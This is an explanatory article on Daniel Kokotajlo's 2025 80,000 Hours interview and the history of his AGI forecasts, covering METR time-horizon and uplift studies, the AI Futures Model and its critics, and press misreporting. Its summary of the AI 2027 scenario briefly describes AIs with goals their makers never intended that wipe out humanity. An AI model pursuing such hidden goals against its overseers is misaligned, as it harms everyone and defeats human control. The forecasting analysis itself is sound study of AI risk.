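# Daniel Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2025): his later AGI date and the fast robot economy

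## The interview and the record of Kokotajlo's AGI dates

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster. He directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and earlier worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. He became known for "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it he correctly predicted AI systems that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He was wrong about other things, including a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. OpenAI later dropped the policy, and he kept his equity.

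*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put online on 3 April 2025, brought him a mass audience. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they get good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI does the research that improves AI and its abilities climb rapidly. The systems pass human level around the middle of 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by early 2028. China steals the leading model, both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and by about 2029 machines do most of the economy's work. The story has two endings. In one, the AIs have goals their makers never intended and wipe out humanity in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain uses a few months of its lead over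 China for safety research, which happens to succeed.

Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario on 9 September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The episode came out that October with a written summary, 80,000 Hours' *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025). The longest parts of the episode are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how fast superintelligent AI could then build an economy of robots. AGI is AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive work.

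In the rest of the interview, according to the transcript 80,000 Hours published, Kokotajlo calls it quite plausible that China would steal the weights of a leading American model (the learned numbers that define the model). He says he does not endorse the scenario's happier ending as a plan, and argues for international deals that each side can verify with hardware that tracks the other's chips. He also talks about protecting whistleblowers, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 25 to 30%, though he asks listeners not to take that number very seriously.

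Kokotajlo also mentioned a next scenario, with somewhat later dates and a course of action he could recommend. The project's follow-up came out in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. That date is a goal rather than a forecast.

### Milestones, medians and modes

Much of the confusion about Kokotajlo's dates arises because headlines tend to omit which event a date refers to and where it falls in his range of possible dates.

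The AI Futures Project finds "AGI" too loose a term for modelling, so its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model with an interactive website, uses a series of narrower milestones. The lowest that matters for Kokotajlo's record is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Besides coding, the AI must choose research directions and experiments as well as the best humans do. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work, and it is what the project's forecasters mean by "AGI" in their records. They roughly define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the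 best humans is twice the lead that the best humans have over the median professional.

The other question is statistical. A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously spreads his probability over many years rather than holding a single date. The median date is the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The modal year is the single year he thinks most likely. For AGI these differ because the spread is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could easily take decades.

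Suppose that in April 2025 someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 22% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 30% over the decades after that. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The chances add up to 37% by the end of 2027 and pass 50% in late 2028, so the median is 2028. Moving six points from 2028 to 2029 would shift the median to 2029 but leave the mode at 2027.

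These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo's own spread has the same shape. He told Rodriguez that 80 or 90% of his probability lay within the next ten years or so, with the rest on much later dates, for example after a long AI winter. At the end of December 2025 he gave about 9% to AGI by the end of 2026 and 6% to no AGI even in 2050. His modal year also seems to have stayed the same through several changes to his median. In August 2026 a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog remarked that the modal year had just moved from 2027 to 2028, in an update that otherwise made the group's dates slightly earlier.

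Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion shifted from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text in a livelier style, explained this on the day of release in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a four in five chance of going slower.

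The way the team wrote the story probably made its dates earlier as well. They drafted one period, then wrote what would most plausibly come next, and so on to the end. If a story has five steps in a row, each most likely to take three months but with a one in five chance of taking a year, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will have the story take fifteen months. But there's about a two in three chance that at least one step takes a year.

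Still, readers had some reason to take 2027 as the prediction. The year is in the title, and the foreword calls the scenario a "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. Kokotajlo and colleagues did stress their uncertainty in several places, but the foreword did not plainly state that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were somewhat later, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

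### The dated record

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, compiled Kokotajlo's past forecasts in January 2026 for the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later entries in the table below come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

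| When he gave it | Milestone | His 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-machine intelligence parity, which he read as something like TED-AI | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | Human-level AI | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | "The point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
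| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| September 2025, the interview | AGI | "2029 or something" |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | About mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | By the end of 2028 |
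| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | None given for him alone; the authors put the chance before 2028 at 35 to 65% |

The early rows are the least reliable. In 2018 Kokotajlo put 30% on human-machine parity by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. Lifland worked out the medians from those figures and marks them as guesses. He lists the November 2020 entry with the AGI medians, but it is for a "point of no return", which is a different milestone, so some of the drop from 2050 to 2030 that year may come from the change of milestone. From 2021 on, the record is based mostly on Kokotajlo's own statements at the time, and the dates are usually given only to the year.

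Allowing for those cautions, Kokotajlo's median fell by decades between 2018 and 2022, stayed at 2027 for about two years, and has since moved within a range of roughly four years. The lengthening that Rodriguez asked about is small compared with that earlier drop.

People often get the order of events in 2025 wrong. In February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo announced that he had moved his AGI estimate from 2027 to 2028. Rodriguez gives the correct order in the interview, saying his estimate went "first to 2028 as you were writing it, and then to 2029". The 80,000 Hours episode summary wrongly gives 2027 as his median at publication, and applies that date to superintelligence rather than AGI. His estimate changed only once between the scenario and the interview, from 2028 to 2029. He defends the 2029 date to Rodriguez by citing a revised forecasting model and new measurements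 of AI coding.

By January 2026 he had moved his AGI date a further year later, to December 2030. In April 2026, after coding agents had progressed faster than he expected, he moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his TED-AI median about a year and a half earlier. The mid-2029 date in the table is December 2030 minus that year and a half.

The milestones are also easiest to mix up in April. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date from April is for an AI that can take over coding, whereas his December 2030 date from January is for one that can take over everything else. He cut his forecast by one and a half years in those three months. Comparing the two dates directly gives two and a half years because it includes the year he expected all along between the two milestones. The August figure, a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, is compatible with an AGI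 median in 2029 and does not show a further step towards earlier AGI.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, mainly because of an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. They put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%, so the median could fall on either side of that date. "Back to 2027" is therefore accurate for the automation of AI research, but AGI itself has only about even odds of arriving by then. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. The group had been vague about this assumption until August 2026, so the older rows aren't strictly comparable.

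### The press reports of January 2026

When Kokotajlo's median was the latest it had been in years, several newspapers reported an even later date. The Guardian's article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the new forecast set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence and that autonomous coding would probably come in the early 2030s instead of 2027. TechCentral.ie repeated the 2034 date and wrote that humanity goes extinct in the scenario by the mid-2030s, instead of by mid-2030.

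Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI that month was December 2030. The articles misread the website for the new AI Futures Model, where visitors can set the parameters and see the resulting dates. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post all treated the site's default dates as Kokotajlo's. Those dates came from Lifland's parameters, and Lifland's median for AGI in January 2026 was January 2035, about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

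The displayed date came from a single run with every parameter at its median value, so it was not a median even for Lifland. The median of many runs with varying parameters can differ a good deal from that result. Both also differ from what a forecaster believes after allowing for the model's faults. Lifland, for example, put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than his model's date.

The newspapers then compared this output with 2027, which had been Kokotajlo's modal, or single most likely, year. The resulting "delay" of up to seven years compares his old mode with a model run on another man's assumptions, and in places it also compares different milestones. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, so both figures were his but they were different statistics. His median AGI date had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means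 the middle of that year.

The reporters had the direction right, and the Guardian did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project had also made the mistake easy to make. In its December announcement, it described a "roughly 3-5 year shift in our median for full coding automation" and explained only much further down that the comparison used Lifland's parameters. The project concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it has since changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters.

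## The evidence he gave for a later date

When Rodriguez asked what had pushed his estimate back, Kokotajlo first said that his team had improved its timelines model and the new version gave a later date. Among events in the world, he said the biggest was a study of how long a coding task AI can finish, followed by an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Later in the conversation he called GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, "a very small update".

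These reasons fit his move from 2028 to 2029. In February 2025 he had given a different main reason for his earlier move, from 2027 to 2028. This was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which Eli Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. The forecaster first estimates when AI will reach top scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems in AI research engineering, and then lists the ways in which the real job is harder than the test. Real projects run for months, involve huge bodies of code and often give no quick signal of success. The forecaster estimates how long AI will need to close each of these gaps and adds up the times. Anyone who had assumed that an AI with top scores would be nearly ready for the real job has to add years to their forecast. Kokotajlo said that disappointing returns from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts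 of text, had probably made him more receptive to the argument.

He doesn't mention any of this to Rodriguez. He says instead that the task-length study "by itself kind of shifted my timelines back a little bit", but the study came out in March 2025, too late to explain a change he announced in February.

### How METR measures time horizons

The study came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI by how long a skilled human needs to do the tasks it can complete. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and 14 of the 170 take eight hours or more.

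METR first timed human experts on the tasks and then had AI systems attempt the same ones. For each AI, it fitted a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the point where it crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeds at some tasks near that length and fails at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

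Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Kokotajlo rounded the doubling time to six months and called the trend "the single most important metric to be tracking".

### Extending the line

In the interview, Kokotajlo extends the trend to AI that can do month-long coding tasks with 80% reliability, which he thinks might be close to automating large parts of AI research. He doesn't work out the dates, but they can be calculated from the trend. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. At six months per doubling, that is 44 months from March 2025. For 80% reliability, the starting point is only about 15 minutes, so it takes 9.4 doublings, or 56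 months.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | July 2029 | September 2030 |
| Six months | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| Four months | September 2027 | May 2028 |

A study of rapid progress could lengthen a forecast because, at the six-month pace, AI would not reliably complete month-long coding tasks until late 2029, and the AI 2027 scenario required much faster progress.

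The starting values matter less than the doubling time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Using these figures with a six-month doubling time moves the dates by less than a month at 50% and by two to three months at 80%. A larger error is possible because the times humans take on the tasks are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about seven months if the doubling time is six months. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

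Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth may have come from this easier range. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed, which is reassuring for the part of the trend line that Kokotajlo extends.

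It is less certain what a month-long horizon would mean in practice. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, since they come with full instructions and a computer can score the result. A two-hour task is also one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who knew the project would often be quicker. An AI that passes month-long tests of this kind could still be well short of replacing an engineer, let alone of AGI.

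### The developer study and its successors

Kokotajlo's other piece of evidence was a randomised trial from the same organisation, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

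Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

Kokotajlo drew two conclusions. The first, he told Rodriguez, was that there is "a lot more breathing room" if AI barely speeds up programmers today. If AI that can manage only hour-long tasks already made programmers 25% faster, AI that could manage month-long tasks would presumably make them far faster, and AI research would soon accelerate. This reasoning assumes that the speed-up grows fairly smoothly as AI handles longer tasks, which it may not. A tool that often fails can take more time to check than it saves, and then become very useful within a few model generations.

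Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling him that their coding assistants made them much faster, and some thought overall progress had doubled in speed. He also took the study to suggest that "the more bullish people are just wrong". That conclusion is stronger than the study's numbers support. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would without AI, but they were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who claims to be twice as fast and overestimates by the same factor is still about a third faster.

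He added that the trial was "hard mode" for the AI, because the programmers were experts on large, established codebases and mostly had little practice with AI tools. The codebases were large, averaging 1.1 million lines. His point about practice is only partly right, because 93% of the developers had used language models before, typically for tens to hundreds of hours, though only 44% had used Cursor.

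The result soon became outdated. In August 2025, before the interview, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, making them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

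METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

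Later measurements point to larger effects, though none of them repeats the clean comparison of 2025:

- In a METR survey of 349 technical workers from May 2026, the typical respondent said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the size of the effect, and after the 2025 trial it has good reason to doubt self-reports.
- Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output there. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.
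- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave everyone the same job of making a model-training script run faster, and assigned them at random to one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the figure measures progress between two models released in the same year, and the total effect of AI could be larger.

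Kokotajlo was right to distrust self-reports in September 2025. But he used a trial of tools from that spring to judge how much time was left, and the tools were changing within months.

### GPT-5 and the puzzle of faster growth

GPT-5 raised the record 50% horizon to 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous record was 1 hour 50 minutes, and the record at 80% reliability rose from 20 minutes to 25, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the score. Kokotajlo judged this to be on trend or slightly above it. He still took the release as slight evidence for a later date, because the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been very large and the name GPT-5 suggested another such leap. He had to allow some chance of one before the release, and could rule it out afterwards.

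The same reasoning helps explain why he lengthened his forecast while horizons were growing faster than before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also lengthened his that August and explained why in more detail. In Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he calculates that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had thought progress in 2025 might be much faster still, with horizons of eight hours by the summer. A forecast should change when events differ from what the forecaster expected, and progress in 2025 was slower than Greenblatt had expected, even though it was faster than in earlier years.

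Greenblatt also suspected that most of the acceleration came from a single jump, with OpenAI's o3 model in April. He expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double about every 170 days from then on, which would mean month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2029, four years away. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He cut his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress had also made him more confident that the trend would last.

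He was more cautious than Kokotajlo on two points. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that horizons would soon start doubling about twice as fast as he expected, and estimated that Kokotajlo would say about 35%. He also thought it would probably take around two years to get from month-long benchmark tasks to fully automated research engineering. The six-month line reaches reliable month-long coding at the end of 2029. In August 2025 that was also Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, which leaves no room for such a gap. For that date to hold, progress would have to speed up along the way, or month-long coding would have to be nearly enough for AGI.

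### The revised model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project didn't publish the model Kokotajlo had cited first until the end of December 2025, so listeners couldn't check it before then. The older version, a supplement to AI 2027, had used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's horizons and the other used benchmarks and gaps. The new AI Futures Model simulates the whole process of AI research. Computing power, human labour and AI labour produce better AI, which then does more of the coding. A later stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model also allows growth in computing power and staff to slow.

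The project attributed most of the later date to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research in the years before it can do all the coding. The developer study had cast doubt on the same speed-up, so the two reasons Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez overlap.

The older version had already drawn heavy criticism. In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized a curve that the forecasters had weighted heavily. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.9. Infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

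On such a curve, the starting point has little effect on the arrival date. Suppose AI in March 2025 had been a thousand times worse, with an 80% horizon of about one second instead of 15 minutes. Month-long tasks would then arrive five years later with constant six-month doublings, but only about 15 months later on the accelerating curve. Titotal therefore argued that the early date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, not the data, and that the past record gave weak support for that shape. He also found errors in the code and a publicly shared graph that didn't match the model.

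Lifland replied for the authors, accepting several of the points and correcting the errors but keeping the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that handles one-year projects as well as any human has little left to learn before it can handle two-year projects, so the doublings must eventually get easier. This is a reasonable argument for eventual acceleration, but it gives little reason to think that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, and titotal's criticism still holds on both points.

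GPT-5 was an early test of AI 2027's accelerating curve. A commenter named β-redex, replying to tdo, pointed out that the curve projected a time horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

The revised model then erred in the other direction. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given that less than a 4% chance.

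### Why the forecast shortened again

The April 2026 revision rested largely on faster doubling and on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that winter. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, describes how quickly the model overtook expectations. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though it had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

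She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks. The enlarged set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. In May, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The evidence for the growth rate was stronger. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but cautioned that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and companies had trained their models hardest.

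As horizons became hard to interpret, the AI Futures Project turned to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, as a measure for its August 2026 update. Uplift is more directly relevant to the forecast because an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI accelerates research, but it is harder to measure than success on a test, as METR's abandoned comparisons show. A year earlier, the apparent lack of uplift had been one of Kokotajlo's reasons for a later date, and now its growth was a reason for an earlier one.

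Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The Opus 4.6 reading is rough, but it favours the fast row of the table. Starting from one hour in March 2025, six-month doublings would have given under four hours by February 2026, and four-month doublings nearly seven. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, which is above both, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the six-month figure. The comparison needs caution because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

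The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that time horizons are much shorter for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, which he infers from models' general benchmark scores, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also grew tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend, and if that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

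## Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down first

Extending the time-horizon trend gives a date for AGI only if progress continues at the same pace, and Kokotajlo doubted that it would. He described one force that should slow AI progress within a few years and two that should speed it up. His forecast depended on whether the slowdown or the speedup came first.

A shortage of money would slow AI progress. AI companies had been roughly tripling their training compute, the computation used to train a model, every year. At that rate, spending grows ninefold in two years, and Kokotajlo thought even very rich companies could not keep this up for more than a couple of years. He thought growth in staff and in practice tasks for the models might also taper off.

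He also conjectured about why compute matters so much for long tasks. An AI can probably handle tasks about as long as the ones it trained on, and training on tasks ten times longer takes at least ten times the compute. He could not verify this because he no longer worked at an AI company, but it fits the older trend. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.1 years, so time horizons could double every seven or eight months at best. If compute grew by only 50% a year, a doubling would take about 20 months.

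The strict form of the conjecture now looks too pessimistic. By early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Unless companies were increasing the compute for long-task training just as fast, some of that growth must have come from better training methods or from models applying what they had learned to longer tasks.

The second of those gains is one of two forces that Kokotajlo thought could speed up AI progress. Long tasks require general skills, such as planning and noticing when an approach is failing. People can use these skills to complete a ten-year project without having practised on others of that length. Kokotajlo imagined that AI had perhaps 10% of the necessary skills and so tended to fail after an hour. Once it had nearly all of them, it should manage tasks far longer than any in its training. The other force is AI's contribution to AI research. In September 2025, he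 saw no clear sign of either.

Small differences in the speed of progress would then grow. If progress ran slightly ahead of the trend, AI would begin to accelerate research before spending slowed. If it ran slightly behind, spending would slow first, which would delay everything else.

### How even odds produce 2029

Kokotajlo said he was about 50/50 on whether acceleration or a plateau would come first, "which is why I would say like 2029 or something". Rodriguez was surprised that an even split between such different futures gave that date, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure he had an intuitive explanation. He said only that his best guesses for when each would happen fell in roughly the same years.

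Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a fast future, in which AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, with each year equally likely. The other 50% is a slow future, made up of a 35% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, again spread evenly, and a 15% chance that it arrives later or never. The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% at the end of 2029, so that is the overall median. The fast future alone has a median at the end of 2027 and the slow one in spring 2034, so the overall median is typical of neither.

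If the shape of each future stays the same and only the odds change, the median moves to spring 2029 at 60/40 in favour of the fast future and to mid-2031 at 40/60. Two forecasters who barely disagree about which future is likelier can therefore give dates more than two years apart, and one forecaster can move his date by a year on fairly modest evidence. In the example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is also 85%, in line with the 80 to 90% Kokotajlo gave for the next ten years or so.

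### The objection that something is missing

Many people who expect AGI later believe that current AI lacks something essential. Kokotajlo discussed two candidates, data efficiency and online learning (learning on the job). AI needs far more training than a person to become good at a job. People also keep improving as they work, but companies mostly leave a model's weights alone once customers are using it.

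His main reply was that prominent experts had said for a decade that deep learning could not manage causal reasoning or common sense, and a few years later it could. He also thought companies would put far more effort into data efficiency if it began to hold them back.

Another reply was that AI might not need to overcome these weaknesses first. Early aeroplanes used much more energy than birds, but with enough petrol they could carry loads no bird could lift. A company could likewise spend $10 billion training an inefficient learner to do AI research. The automated researchers might then make decades of progress in a year or two, and find the missing methods themselves. This approach works best for skills that money can buy practice in. Coding offers plenty of practice with quick results, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

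Kokotajlo still gave a 30 to 40% chance that the objection was broadly right and the current paradigm would stall over the next few years. He didn't say how this related to his 50/50 split, but it would account for most of the 50% he gave to progress slowing first. Even then, he thought a new paradigm had a strong chance of arriving within the decade, since changes as large as the rise of language models had been coming several times a decade.

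Kokotajlo relies too heavily on the historical argument. He cites failed predictions from memory, and those are easier to remember than predictions that held. Some of the limits were also real until a new method overcame them. On ARC-AGI, a set of pattern puzzles, AI made rapid progress once companies had built models that reason at length before answering, so critics of the older models could say they had been right about those models. Kokotajlo accepted this, but pointed out that he had predicted the new method and that it had arrived within a few years. That is good evidence that obstacles tend to be overcome within a decade, but much weaker evidence about whether this happens by 2029 or by 2033, which his median depends on.

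A more systematic record supports Kokotajlo, with limits. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. But forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, and many of the largest surprises came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answer.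 Data efficiency and learning on the job matter most in fields that give AI less to practise on.

### The signs he said he would watch

Rodriguez asked what evidence Kokotajlo would look for over the next six to twelve months. He named the METR trend, breakthroughs such as online learning, and any early drop in investment.

The METR trend steepened. Epoch AI linked the wider acceleration to reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the METR measure became less useful to Kokotajlo. By the time Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, they no longer knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

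More than a year after the interview, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This weakens the claim that current methods cannot produce models that learn from practice. But one game is a narrow test, and a model can improve at it without updating its weights on the job, which is the kind of learning Kokotajlo had described.

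Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue helps pay for compute, so growth on this scale makes it less likely that funding will run out early.

Kokotajlo had also called for more studies of how much AI speeds up research. A study from inside an AI company changed his forecast.

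### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team put in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

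The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

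When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" and that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

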